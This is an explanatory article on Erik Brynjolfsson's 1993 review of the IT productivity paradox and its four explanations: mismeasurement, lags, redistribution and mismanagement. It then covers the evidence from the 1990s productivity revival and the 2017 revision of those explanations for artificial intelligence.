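# Brynjolfsson's 1993 Review of the IT Productivity Paradox and Its Reuse for AI

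## The 1993 review: the missing gains from computers and four explanations

The productivity paradox of information technology (IT) is that heavy spending on computers in the 1970s and 1980s did not show up as faster productivity growth. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at the MIT Sloan School of Management, reviewed the research on it in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993), an article in *Communications of the ACM*. He sorted the proposed explanations under four headings: mismeasurement, lags, redistribution and mismanagement. In 2017 he and two co-authors revised the list to explain why artificial intelligence had so far done little to raise measured productivity.

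The paradox owes much of its fame to one sentence that Robert Solow, an MIT economist, wrote in 1987, the year he won the Nobel Prize. It appeared in *We'd Better Watch Out*, his *New York Times Book Review* piece on Stephen Cohen and John Zysman's book *Manufacturing Matters*. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing, but said they did not need to show a break in productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out. He wrote that everyone felt a technological revolution had taken place, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark was an aside, and Solow gave no figures for computers and no explanation.

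### Productivity and the slowdown after 1973

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, with output adjusted for inflation. It rises when workers gain skills, when they have more machinery to work with, or when a firm finds a better way of doing things. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so extra machinery does not raise it by itself. Economists calculate TFP with a production function, an equation that gives the output to expect from each combination of inputs. Martin Baily and Robert Gordon used this version in *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power* (1988):

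TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth in labour) − (capital's share of income × growth in capital)

Suppose that output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 5%, and that labour receives three quarters of all income. Labour productivity then grows by about 2%, and TFP by 3 − 0.75 − 1.25 = 1%. Economists cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of measured labour and capital from output growth. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) points out that any error in measuring labour or capital therefore ends up in TFP.

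Both measures slowed in the United States after 1973. Output per hour in nonfarm business grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, 1.2% a year from 1973 to 1979, and 1.4% a year from 1979 to 1990, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*. Its *Contributions to labor productivity growth* shows that TFP growth fell from 2.0% a year in 1960–73 to zero in 1973–81. Meanwhile, the computing power delivered to the US economy rose more than a hundredfold between 1970 and the early 1990s.

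The missing gains were harder to explain because service industries owned over 80% of the IT, and productivity was weakest there. Baily and Gordon found that output per hour in manufacturing grew by 3.4% a year in 1979–87, faster than before 1973. In the rest of nonfarm business it grew by 0.3% a year, down from 2.3% before 1973.

### What the studies found

Brynjolfsson ran a computerised search of 30 leading journals in information systems and economics, and talked to researchers in the field. He listed 17 principal empirical studies, several of them still working papers.

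The most widely cited work was by Stephen Roach, an economist at Morgan Stanley. Roach divided the workforce into production workers and information workers, roughly blue-collar and white-collar staff. Between the mid-1970s and 1986, output per production worker rose by 16.9% while output per information worker fell by 6.6%, although offices had received most of the new equipment. Roach concluded that the country's productivity shortfall was among information workers.

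Brynjolfsson objected that output per information worker is a poor measure of those workers' productivity. Suppose a firm with ten truck drivers and two clerks delivers 120 loads a day, then buys scheduling software that lets it replace two drivers with one clerk. If it still delivers 120 loads, loads per clerk fall from 60 to 40, but loads per employee rise from 10 to about 11. As evidence that this happens in practice, he cited Paul Osterman's work on clerks, since clerical employment often grows after computers arrive. Osterman's numbers support that argument less than the citation implies. Paul Attewell, who reviewed many of the same studies in *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox* (1994), reported Osterman's estimate that, for a given output, each 10% increase in an industry's computers went with a 1.8% fall in clerical employment between 1972 and 1978.

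A more direct test is to estimate a production function with IT capital as a separate input. If computers raise output, businesses with more of them should produce more than their labour and other equipment can explain. Gary Loveman tried this with five years of data on 60 manufacturing business units and found that IT's contribution was approximately zero in almost every subsample. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt used government data for all of US manufacturing and estimated that an additional dollar of IT brought in about 80 cents of value, which suggests that firms had bought too much. This estimate covers only additional spending, so firms may still have earned a good return on the computers they bought first.

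Other results for manufacturing were less bleak. Anitesh Barua and two colleagues reexamined Loveman's data, looking at intermediate results such as stock turnover, product quality and capacity use. IT improved three of the five measures, though usually by too little to affect profits or market share. Peter Weill found gains from transaction-processing systems but none from sales-support systems or email. Donald Siegel and Zvi Griliches found that industries with more investment in computers had faster TFP growth in the 1980s. They also found the government data too unreliable to support more elaborate tests.

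In services, William Cron and Marion Sobol studied 138 wholesalers of medical supplies. On average IT made no significant difference, but heavy users tended to have either very good or very bad results. This led to the idea that computers amplify the management a firm already has, helping well-organised firms and adding to the confusion in badly organised ones. Paul Strassmann found no correlation between IT spending and return on investment in 38 service companies. A study of two large Canadian banks between 1974 and 1987 found that IT had quite a low effect on TFP.

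Brynjolfsson warned that much of this evidence rested on poor data. The data set used in both Loveman's study and Barua's could be particularly unreliable. The Canadian study had to treat time deposits as an input to banking and demand deposits as an output, a choice he found hard to understand. But the manufacturing studies gave reasonable estimates for inputs other than IT, and he conceded that there might be "something worrisome, or at least special, about IT".

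Attewell took the evidence more seriously because it came from several levels. In several studies, firms that spent heavily on IT did no better than other firms in their industry. The argument that productivity would have been even worse without computers could account for a poor figure for a whole sector, but it does not explain this result.

### The problem of scale

For Brynjolfsson, the national figures were a weak part of the case against computers, and he gave a rough calculation to show why. The country's stock of IT capital was worth about 10% of gross national product (GNP), the yearly output of its residents and businesses. Suppose that this stock earned a return of 20% a year:

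10% × 20% = 2% of GNP

All the computers in the country made GNP about 2% larger than it would have been without them. That stock took about 30 years to build up, so computers added an average of 2% ÷ 30, or roughly 0.06%, a year to growth. He calculated that with any assumed return between −20% and +40%, the effect on growth would not exceed about 0.1% a year. The slowdown that Baily and Gordon were trying to explain was about 1.6 percentage points a year, many times too large for computers to have caused or reversed it.

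He did the same calculation for one employee. The average white-collar worker had about $10,000 of IT, which at a 20% return would add $2,000 a year to output, while the worker's salary and overheads came to around $100,000. The first explanation listed in Jack Triplett's *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1999) makes the same point: computers made up a small share of output and of the capital stock, so in an economic sense they were not everywhere.

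A thirty-year average doesn't show how quickly the stock of computers was growing by the end of the period. Real investment in computers rose by 24% a year in 1979–87, according to the official figures that Baily and Gordon used. Brynjolfsson therefore predicted that, at current rates of growth, computers should have a noticeable effect on GNP in the near future if they were productive. US productivity growth did pick up from about 1995. However, the calculation could not explain results like Loveman's, because he compared businesses with one another and did not need to detect the effect of computers in a national total.

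### Four explanations

That left the question of why researchers had been unable to document gains after so much effort. Brynjolfsson took his grouping of explanations partly from Baily and Gordon, who had listed five reasons why computers might not have brought gains in offices: the time people need to learn, the use of information to take business from rivals, waste, better working conditions, and services to customers that the statistics miss. Brynjolfsson kept four of these as headings and moved working conditions under mismeasurement.

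**Mismeasurement.** To compare output in different years, statisticians divide its monetary value by a price index, or deflator. If a price rises because the product is better, and the index doesn't adjust for the improvement, real growth is counted as inflation. Managers mostly credited IT with improvements that price indexes handle badly, such as variety, speed and customer service. A clothing maker that offers shirts in more colours and sizes loses some economies of scale, so each shirt costs more to make. Customers may value the choice, but by the usual measures the firm appears less productive than one that makes a single shirt in a single size.

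Banking shows how much the official figures could miss. Customers like cash machines because they are open all night, but the output figures did not count this convenience. Brynjolfsson noted that cash machines could even lower measured productivity if they led people to write fewer cheques. For some industries, the government assumed that output moved in line with labour. Baily and Gordon show the effect of that assumption in banking, where official output per worker did not grow in 1948–73 and grew by 0.05% a year in 1973–87. But surveys of banks found that cheques processed per hour of work rose from 265 in 1971 to 825 in 1986.

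Inputs can be mismeasured too. Firms usually book software and training as costs in the year they pay for them, although the benefits last for several years. While this spending keeps rising, each year's larger expense hides the returns on earlier spending, an idea Brynjolfsson later developed into the productivity J-curve. Edward Denison, a specialist in growth statistics, also argued that the deflator for computers fell too fast. If he was right, the statistics overstated how much computing power firms had bought in recent years and attributed to computer makers productivity gains that belonged to their customers.

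Measurement error can explain a slowdown only if it has grown worse over time. By that test, Baily and Gordon judged that errors were unlikely to explain more than a third of the slowdown in output per hour, or about 0.5 of the 1.6 percentage points. Brynjolfsson quotes a more striking result from their paper, revisions that add 2.3% a year to productivity growth in finance, insurance and real estate after 1973. That figure is uncertain because Baily and Gordon had no direct estimate of the errors, so they assumed a plausible size for each industry and added them up. The same assumptions imply an understatement of 1.1% a year before 1973, which leaves only 1.2 percentage points to explain the slowdown in that sector.

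**Lags.** New technology takes time to learn, and a firm that understands this will accept that extra spending on IT at first costs more than it brings in, because the experience will make later use cheaper. Anyone who compares costs and benefits in those early years will think the investment was a mistake. Brynjolfsson mentioned a survey in which many executives expected to wait as long as five years for IT to pay off, and a study of his own that found lags of two to three years before the strongest effects on organisations. That study was about whether IT leads to smaller firms, so it is only indirect evidence of a delay in productivity.

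This is the hopeful explanation, because future gains would have to be large enough to also make up for the early losses. Baily and Gordon had been doubtful because, by 1988, offices had been buying computers for many years, yet productivity growth outside manufacturing had been slowing when learning should have sped it up.

Under the **redistribution** explanation, computers may help the firms that buy them at the expense of other firms. Market research can win customers from a competitor without adding to total output. A trader who learns about the weather or demand before everyone else can profit at someone else's expense. Because the private reward for such information exceeds its value to society, firms will spend too much on gathering it. Against this, Brynjolfsson observed that firms had bought many of their early systems to cut administrative costs, which does not harm rivals, and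 that this was still the main justification at many firms.

The **mismanagement** explanation is that IT may not have been productive even for the firms that bought it. If managers cannot measure a system's benefits, they may fail to adjust targets, jobs and incentives to it, and the time it saves turns into slack. They may also follow rules of thumb from when information was scarce. "Get all readily available information before making a decision" was sensible advice in 1960, but with computers it could overwhelm the decision-maker. Faster machines also create queues of work for each person who has to read, check or approve it, and more spending on IT does not shorten those queues.

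Brynjolfsson discussed the economic historian Paul David's comparison with electricity under mismanagement rather than lags. Factories began to install electric motors around the turn of the twentieth century, but major productivity gains took another twenty years. They came when owners put up new buildings and arranged the machines to suit the flow of work, instead of keeping them close to a steam engine and its shafts. By 1999 Triplett was listing the same comparison as the standard argument for a long lag. The comparison fits either heading, which is a weakness in Brynjolfsson's scheme. He introduced mismanagement as a pessimistic view that IT brings no major benefits "now or in the future", but the factories did become more productive once their owners reorganised them.

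### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in where gains should appear, and when.

| Explanation | In companies that use computers | In the industry or national total | Later on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismeasurement | Gains, visible wherever output is well measured | Real gains, partly missing from the statistics | The gap lasts until measurement improves |
| Lags | Little or nothing at first | Little or nothing at first | Gains large enough to repay the early costs |
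| Redistribution | Higher profits or market share for heavy users | None, because other firms lose as much | No change |
| Mismanagement | None on average | None | None unless firms change how they work |

The evidence available in 1993 already counted against some of these explanations. If redistribution were the main cause, firms that spent heavily on IT should have outperformed their rivals, but neither Loveman nor Strassmann found that they did. Cron and Sobol's study of wholesalers fit mismanagement better, since the same technology went with both the best and the worst results. If mismeasurement were the cause, gains should have been clear in manufacturing, where output is easier to measure than in services, but neither Loveman nor Morrison and Berndt found clear gains there. Brynjolfsson could reply that these studies relied on price indexes that might miss changes in quality. No study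 then available could test lags properly, because that takes many years of data on the same firms. The four explanations are also compatible, since a firm can waste part of its IT budget, wait years for a return on the rest, and still produce improvements that statisticians don't record.

### The verdict and a common misreading

Brynjolfsson leaned towards mismeasurement. In the September 1992 version, he concluded that measurement difficulties "may account for the lion's share of the gap" between what people expected of IT and its apparent performance. His introduction is more cautious and blames problems of measurement and method as much as mismanagement. Neither statement conflicts with Baily and Gordon's limit of one third, because they were explaining the slowdown of the whole economy, while he was explaining why studies of IT had found so little benefit.

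Brynjolfsson wrote in the review that it was too early to say whether the contribution of IT had been below par, and he warned that "a shortfall of evidence is not necessarily evidence of a shortfall". LibreTexts' *The Paradox*, a chapter in a free online course book, quotes the first of these statements, but only after wrongly saying he concluded that IT "had not improved productivity at all". The chapter also dates the article to 1991, as does LibreTexts' *The Productivity Paradox* in another course book, possibly because MIT issued an earlier version, *The Productivity of Information Technology*, as a technical report in December 1991. In the same year as the review, he and Lorin Hitt reported in *New Evidence on the Returns to Information Systems* that the paradox had disappeared by 1991 in their sample of large companies.

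## The 1990s revival: what national, industry and company data showed

US labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*. Economists could use new data from the faster period, known as the 1990s revival, to test the four explanations in the 1993 review.

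The first official figures did not show the revival. In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated productivity growth for 1996 at 0.8%. A year later, after a new survey of working hours and an upward revision to output, it raised the estimate to 1.9%, and by 2007 the figure was 2.7%. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) traces these revisions. It also reports that the Congressional Budget Office raised its ten-year forecast of annual productivity growth from about 1.2% in January 1997 to 2.7% in January 2001.

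### Making computers and using them

Computers can raise national productivity in two ways. The firms that make them can get more computing power from the same labour and capital, which counts as TFP growth. The firms that buy them give each worker more equipment, which raises output per hour but not TFP. Growth accounting separates the two:

labour productivity growth = contribution of IT capital per hour + contribution of other capital per hour + contribution of labour quality + TFP growth

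IT here means computer hardware, software and communications equipment. Labour quality rises when better-educated or more experienced people work a larger share of the hours. Each type of capital is weighted by its share of income, as in Baily and Gordon's formula.

Nobody observes the income computers earn, so two Federal Reserve economists, Oliner and Sichel (2000), estimated it in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*. They assumed that all types of capital earn the same net return, about 4% in 1997. They then added the value a personal computer lost in a year, about 30% through depreciation and 34% through falling prices. A computer therefore had to earn about 68% of its value each year to match other investments.

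The contribution of computer hardware to output growth is the growth rate of the hardware stock multiplied by its share of income. In 1991–95 the stock grew by 17.5% a year and its share of income was 1.4%, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to output growth. In 1996–99 the stock grew by 36% a year and its share was 1.8%, which raised its contribution to about 0.6 points. This fits Brynjolfsson's 1993 prediction.

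Oliner and Sichel used prices to estimate how efficient computer makers were. If chip prices fall steeply while the prices of chip makers' inputs stay the same, chip makers must be getting more out of those inputs, or they would go out of business.

They found that labour productivity growth rose from 1.61% a year in 1991–95 to 2.66% in 1996–99. Using IT and making computers, including the chips inside them, accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) revisited the question in *Explaining a Productive Decade* with revised data and a longer comparison period. The table compares their results with those of Jorgenson and colleagues, who use a broader measure of output that includes the services of housing and household durables. All figures are percentage points a year, and "making IT" includes all chips.

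| Study | Periods compared | Speed-up | From using IT | From making IT | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliner and Sichel | 1991–95 and 1996–99 | 1.05 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Oliner and colleagues | 1973–95 and 1995–2000 | 1.04 | 0.63 | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| Jorgenson and colleagues | 1973–95 and 1995–2000 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) also found a large role for computers in an earlier estimate, *Raising the Speed Limit*. They compared 1990–95 with 1995–98 and found that more capital per hour added 0.49 percentage points to labour productivity growth and faster TFP growth added 0.63, while slower improvement in labour quality subtracted 0.12. They traced much of the TFP gain to the industries that make IT and found little evidence of spillovers to the industries that use it.

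These accounts cannot test the mismanagement explanation directly, because they assume that firms earn a normal return on their computers. If firms had wasted the money, the method would still have counted that return as computers' contribution to growth, and the loss would have appeared as slower TFP growth in the rest of business. Oliner and Sichel found that TFP growth outside computer and chip making added 0.32 points to the speed-up. That is some evidence against widespread waste, although many other things affect TFP.

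The answer also changes if new computers disrupt the firms that install them. Michael Kiley, another Federal Reserve economist, included the cost of this disruption and estimated that computer hardware had reduced output growth by 0.27 percentage points a year in 1985–98. In his version of the lags explanation, the contribution would turn positive once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought he had overstated the cost. His model implied that spending on training, support and upkeep would fall sharply after the boom, but long-established computer systems still need a lot of this spending.

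### Gordon's objection

Robert Gordon, Baily's co-author, doubted that computers had done much for the firms that used them. In 1998 he wrote that "there is something wrong with computers". He argued that they had limited uses in services, that each increase in speed and memory was worth less than the one before, and that much of what people did with them had no productive value.

In a 1999 paper, Gordon examined the revival itself. Productivity usually rises in a boom because firms work their staff and equipment harder. After removing his estimate of this effect, and of changes in how statisticians measured prices, he found that the underlying trend had risen by only about 0.3 points, all of it explained by efficiency gains in making computers. If he was right, the firms that bought computers had contributed nothing to the speed-up, as the mismanagement and redistribution explanations would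 predict.

New data soon weakened this conclusion. After the government revised the national accounts in October 1999, Gordon raised his estimate of the change in trend to 0.5 points, which left 0.2 points that computer manufacturing did not account for. Oliner and Sichel had not tried to separate trend from cycle, which they considered very difficult in the middle of an expansion.

Using several more years of data, Oliner and colleagues estimated that more intensive use of staff and equipment added 0.16 percentage points to the speed-up, but that the disruption of installing so much new equipment subtracted 0.15. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the business cycle explained almost none of the speed-up. After the boom ended, labour productivity grew faster than in the late 1990s, by 2.86% a year in 2000–06, despite the 2001 recession and a sharp fall in IT investment.

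Gordon explained this too, arguing that firms had cut costs to restore their profits. The industry data partly support him, because the industries whose profits fell most between the late 1990s and 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the early 2000s. His argument about the boom is weak for 1995–2000, but his doubts about computers' contribution are harder to dismiss for later years.

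### Which industries sped up

If using computers raises productivity, productivity growth should have sped up the most in the industries with the most computers. Kevin Stiroh of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York tested this using output per worker from 1987 to 1999. In *Investing in Information Technology* (2001), he called an industry IT-intensive if IT made up more than 3.8% of its capital in 1995, the median share.

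| Industries | Number | Rise in productivity growth, 1987–95 to 1995–99 | The same, weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT-producing | 2 | 3.7 points | 3.7 points |
| IT-intensive | 26 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Other | 29 | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |

His longer study, *Information technology and the U.S. productivity revival*, published in final form in 2002, found the same link in a wide range of statistical tests.

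This is the best evidence against redistribution, because gains that firms make at their rivals' expense cancel out in the industry total. One industry could still gain at the expense of another, for instance if brokers with faster computers profited from investors elsewhere. Security brokers recorded some of the largest gains, although Stiroh warned that these might come from how the government measures output in finance.

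His results are also relevant to Gordon's objection, because the boom could explain them only if it had favoured the same industries that had invested most heavily in IT. This revival also began well into an expansion, whereas most earlier ones since the Second World War had begun as the economy came out of a recession.

Oliner and colleagues repeated the test on 60 industries with data to 2005. From 1988–95 to 1995–2005, productivity growth rose by 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points more in IT-intensive industries than in others. But IT explained only a small part of the variation between industries. For the late 1990s alone, the link was also weaker when they measured output by value added, which excludes the materials and services an industry buys from others.

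The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, gave IT less of the credit. Its 2001 report, *US Productivity Growth 1995–2000*, concluded that six sectors accounted for nearly all of the net speed-up in productivity growth: retailing, wholesaling, securities, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. Many other industries had also increased their spending on IT but saw little gain in productivity. In retailing, the report emphasised Walmart's business methods and the competition that forced other chains to copy them.

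Stiroh and McKinsey disagree partly because they measured the revival differently. Stiroh counted the industries where productivity growth had risen, and found 38 of 61. McKinsey added up each sector's contribution to the national total, so gains and losses outside the six leading sectors largely cancelled out. Their explanations also overlap. Walmart's methods relied on computers to track stock and manage suppliers, and Stiroh treated an industry's IT share as a sign of all the changes that came with computers, including new skills and reorganisation. The industries that spent heavily on IT without gaining still count against the view that computers were enough by themselves, though mismanagement or delayed benefits could explain those cases.

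### Returns inside companies

The company studies in the 1993 review had mostly used small samples. Loveman's estimate of the return on IT had a margin of error of more than 300 percentage points in either direction, so his finding of roughly zero was also compatible with very high returns.

For *New Evidence on the Returns to Information Systems*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt used annual surveys of computer managers from 1987 to 1991 at 367 large firms, which together produced about $1.8 trillion of output in 1991. They estimated a production function with four inputs: computers, other capital, IT staff, and all other labour and expenses. This gave the percentage by which output rises when a firm has 1% more computer capital. Multiplying that figure by the ratio of output to computer capital gives the yearly return on a dollar of computers.

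The gross return on computers was 81% for the whole sample and 58% for manufacturing. Brynjolfsson and Hitt could rule out a return of zero and a return no higher than that on other capital. Because these returns are gross, much of them only offset the machines' loss of value. Oliner and Sichel calculated that a personal computer needed to earn a gross return of 68% in 1997 to be worth buying. The required return was probably lower in the period Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied, because computer prices were falling more slowly.

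Their results weaken the claim that firms were wasting their money on computers. The contribution of computers hardly changed between 1987 and 1991, which suggests that returns were already high in 1987 and that earlier studies probably missed some of the benefits because of poor data. But company data can't rule out redistribution, which is why the industry results matter.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt's later study, *Computing Productivity* (2003), followed 527 large firms from 1987 to 1994. They compared the growth of each firm's computer stock with the growth of its productivity over periods of one to seven years. Computers contributed about as much as they cost over one year, and up to five times as much over five to seven years. The data did not allow longer comparisons, so the study cannot show whether the benefits peaked at seven years or kept growing.

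Many readers took this as evidence for lags, but Oliner and colleagues disagreed. The study always measured computers and productivity over the same period, so it did not test whether productivity rises some years after a purchase. Oliner and colleagues thought the result showed that firms buy computers and reorganise at different times. In any one year a firm may do one without the other, but over seven years it tends to do both. Both readings imply that the full benefit takes years to appear. They differ on whether a firm must wait for it after buying the machines or can shorten the delay by reorganising at the same time.

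### Do successful companies simply buy more computers?

In the first study, returns on computers were highest at firms whose shareholders were also doing well. Good managers may make better use of computers, but prosperous firms can also afford more of them, so the computers could be a result of the firms' success.

The 2003 study removes part of this problem by looking at changes within each firm. Companies that have always been well run therefore don't skew the results, though companies that begin to do well and then spend the proceeds on computers still do. Stiroh dealt with the order of events by measuring IT in 1995, before the gains he was trying to explain, but an industry that expected good years might have invested in advance.

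Sinan Aral, Brynjolfsson and D. J. Wu tested the objection more directly in *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?* (2006). They used a business software vendor's records of when each customer bought a system and when it began using it, often much later. If success led firms to buy software, performance should already have been better at purchase. For the main type of system, which manages a firm's internal operations, performance was better only once the system was in use. For the add-on systems that firms usually bought later, performance was already better at purchase. Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu called this a "virtuous cycle", in which firms that benefit from IT go on to buy more of it. Success therefore explains some of the spending on computers but is unlikely to explain all of the link between that spending and productivity.

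Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang used stock market values to estimate what computers were worth to firms. In *Intangible Assets* (2002), they found that each dollar of a firm's computer capital was associated with about ten dollars of market value. If a dollar's worth of computers were itself worth ten dollars, every firm would rush to buy more. The researchers concluded that most of the extra value came from intangible capital that firms had built up around their computers, such as new work processes and trained staff.

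They also found that investors valued computers most highly at firms that had reorganised work, for example by using teams and giving employees more say in decisions. This narrows the mismanagement explanation to the claim that IT yields low returns at firms that keep their old ways of working. The ten-to-one ratio is still a correlation, and good management or a strong market position could raise both a firm's share price and its spending on computers.

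### Did changes in measurement create the revival?

Statisticians changed their methods during these years, and some changes, such as improvements to the consumer price index, made growth look faster. In the data Oliner and Sichel used, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had applied the new methods only back to 1995, which created an artificial break when the revival began. Oliner and Sichel adjusted the earlier years to match, so the 1.05-point speed-up they reported does not include this effect.

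In October 1999 the government also began to count business software as investment instead of a running cost. This raised measured output and the measured stock of IT, which made IT look more important. It did not create the revival, because the new software figures also covered earlier decades. In Oliner and Sichel's accounts, software's contribution to annual labour productivity growth rose only from 0.21 percentage points in 1991–95 to 0.26 in 1996–99.

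The reason chip prices fell faster after 1995 is less settled. Oliner and Sichel took the faster fall as a sign of faster technical progress, and noted that the profit margins of Intel, the largest chip maker, had risen. They and Ana Aizcorbe later found that margins across the industry had narrowed between 1995 and 2001. The accounts had therefore recorded some of the effect of narrower margins as greater efficiency.

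### After 2000

The revival showed that computers could raise productivity, but economists still disagreed about why the gains had lasted only a decade. Jorgenson and colleagues attributed almost 80% of the first speed-up to making and using IT, but only 24% of the improvement in 2000–05 over 1973–95. Most of the growth in 2000–05 came from total factor productivity outside the IT industries and from other kinds of capital.

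This later TFP growth may have been a delayed return on the computers of the 1990s. In *Information and communications technology as a general-purpose technology*, Basu and Fernald (2007) argued that industries that invest in IT should at first have lower TFP, while they reorganise and learn, and higher TFP only after a long lag. They found that US industry data fit this pattern. Oliner and colleagues looked for a simpler version of the pattern, but found that productivity growth in the industries with the most IT in 2000 did not speed up more than in others over the next five years.

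They also estimated how the figures would change if the national accounts counted investment in intangible capital, such as the time staff spend redesigning a business, as output. With it included, labour productivity growth fell from 2.95% a year in 1995–2000 to 2.43% in 2000–06 instead of rising. The estimate assumes that firms build intangible capital as they buy IT, and this assumption alone makes a slowdown after the IT boom likely. A separate estimate without this assumption also showed intangible investment growing much more slowly after 2000.

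By the mid-2000s, official figures also showed productivity growing more slowly than in the late 1990s, even though firms still had their computers and the new ways of working they had built around them. Wang and Pearson, in *Productivity in the Slow Lane* (2014), found that both the rise in TFP growth and its later fall were widespread across industries.

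## The 2017 revision for AI: false hopes, lags and the J-curve

By 2017 economists faced a similar puzzle. US productivity growth had more than halved since the 1990s revival and slowed in almost every other rich country, while technology companies reported rapid progress in AI. Brynjolfsson went back to his 1993 list of explanations with Daniel Rock, then a doctoral student at MIT, and Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago. They circulated *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* in 2017 and published the final version in 2019. Its subtitle, *A Clash of Expectations and Statistics*, repeats a heading from the 1993 review. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in a footnote that their explanations parallel the earlier ones "to some extent".

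The two puzzles differ slightly. By 1993 firms had been buying computers for decades, and researchers were looking for the resulting productivity gains. In 2017 few firms used AI heavily, so the conflict was between technologists' expectations for the future and statistics about the past.

### The two lists compared

| 1993 | 2017 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| – | False hopes | New |
| Mismeasurement | Mismeasurement | No longer the favoured explanation |
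| Redistribution | Concentrated distribution and rent dissipation | Now includes the waste when firms fight over the gains |
| Lags | Implementation and restructuring lags | Now the favoured explanation, with electrification as its main example |
| Mismanagement | – | No heading of its own; partly returns as slow reorganisation |

The "false hopes" explanation is that the technology will never raise productivity as much as people expect. Nuclear power, for example, never became too cheap to meter, and passenger jets no longer fly at supersonic speeds. AI had also fallen short of earlier predictions, such as the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating it within a generation.

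Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much a few AI applications might raise productivity. The United States had about 3.5 million professional drivers among 122 million private employees. If driverless vehicles let 1.5 million drivers do the work of all 3.5 million, the economy could produce the same output with 120 million people, and labour productivity would rise by about 1.7%, or 0.17% a year over ten years. Replacing 60% of call-centre workers would add about 1% in total. Together these gains come to less than 0.3 percentage points a year, while productivity growth had slowed by 1.5 points. The case for optimism therefore depended on AI having much wider effects.

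The 2017 paper's examples of redistribution were online advertising and automated trading, two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time. The productivity gap between leading and average firms had also widened, but uneven gains do not prove that firms waste enough competing for them to cancel out the total gain.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors did not say why they dropped mismanagement as an explanation. One likely reason is that the 1990s revival and later company studies had weakened the claim that firms were wasting their money on computers. Much of the idea survives in their discussion of lags, which includes failures that would have counted as mismanagement in 1993. They cite evidence that most attempts by firms to transform themselves around a major new technology fail, and that productivity gains at some established firms offset losses at others.

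### Why mismeasurement lost its place

By 2017, mismeasurement had gained new supporters as an explanation, because people were spending a lot of time on free services, such as Google and Facebook, that add little to gross domestic product (GDP). Two studies tested whether measurement errors had grown worse after 2004, as Baily and Gordon had done for the 1970s.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, corrected the official figures for several suspected errors, including errors in price indexes for IT equipment and missing investment in intangible capital. The corrections raised labour productivity growth after 2004 but raised it more for 1995–2004, so the slowdown became slightly larger. One reason is that the United States made far less of its own computer and communications equipment after 2004, so errors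 in measuring its prices had less effect on GDP. Growth had also slowed in industries with fairly reliable output figures, such as retailing and most of manufacturing.

They treated most of the benefit of free online services as something people produce for themselves in their own time, like a game of football with their children. This benefit improves people's lives, but productivity statistics cover only market production.

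In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) calculated how much output would have to be missing from official statistics for mismeasurement to explain the slowdown. Without the slowdown, US GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or about $8,400 per person. The largest estimate he found of consumers' gains from the internet, which includes a generous value for their time online, was less than a third of that amount.

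Syverson's other tests supported the same conclusion. Productivity growth had not slowed more in countries with larger IT sectors or in those where households spent more on IT. If the IT industries had produced all the missing output, their labour productivity would have risen by 363% in 11 years. He also checked whether firms were paying workers to make products that they then gave away, which would make national income exceed measured output. Income did exceed output, but the gap began in 1998, during the revival, and came from high profits rather than wages.

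These results rule out mismeasurement as the main cause, but it may still contribute. In *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2020), Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock still thought that growing benefits from free digital goods made up a meaningful part of the missing output.

### The argument for lags

In the abstract of the 2017 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues judged that lags had "likely been the biggest contributor to the paradox". Lags would explain how AI could be as promising as technologists believed while productivity growth was as slow as the statistics showed.

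Brynjolfsson and colleagues begin by arguing that one decade's productivity growth barely predicts the next. Using US data from 1948 to 2016, they compared average growth over ten-year periods with growth over the preceding ten years. Past growth explained less than 1% of the variation in later growth for labour productivity (an R-squared of 0.009) and about 2% for TFP (0.023). The test has 50 observations, but the periods overlap and the data cover fewer than seven separate decades. The result doesn't support optimism either, because a slow decade is little guide to whether the next will be fast or slow.

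They expected faster growth because they considered AI a general-purpose technology, one that people use widely, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. The steam engine, for example, first pumped water out of coal mines and later led to railways, which in turn led to standard time. Machine learning seemed to qualify because many jobs involve some kind of prediction, because systems improve as they receive more data, and because better machine vision makes possible other inventions such as driverless cars. In 2017 this was a judgement about AI's potential, since most of those inventions did not yet exist or were not in wide use.

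General-purpose technologies need a large stock of equipment before they can affect national figures, which is the problem of scale from the 1993 review. Computers reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5%, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the integrated circuit was invented. Ten years earlier, their share was half that.

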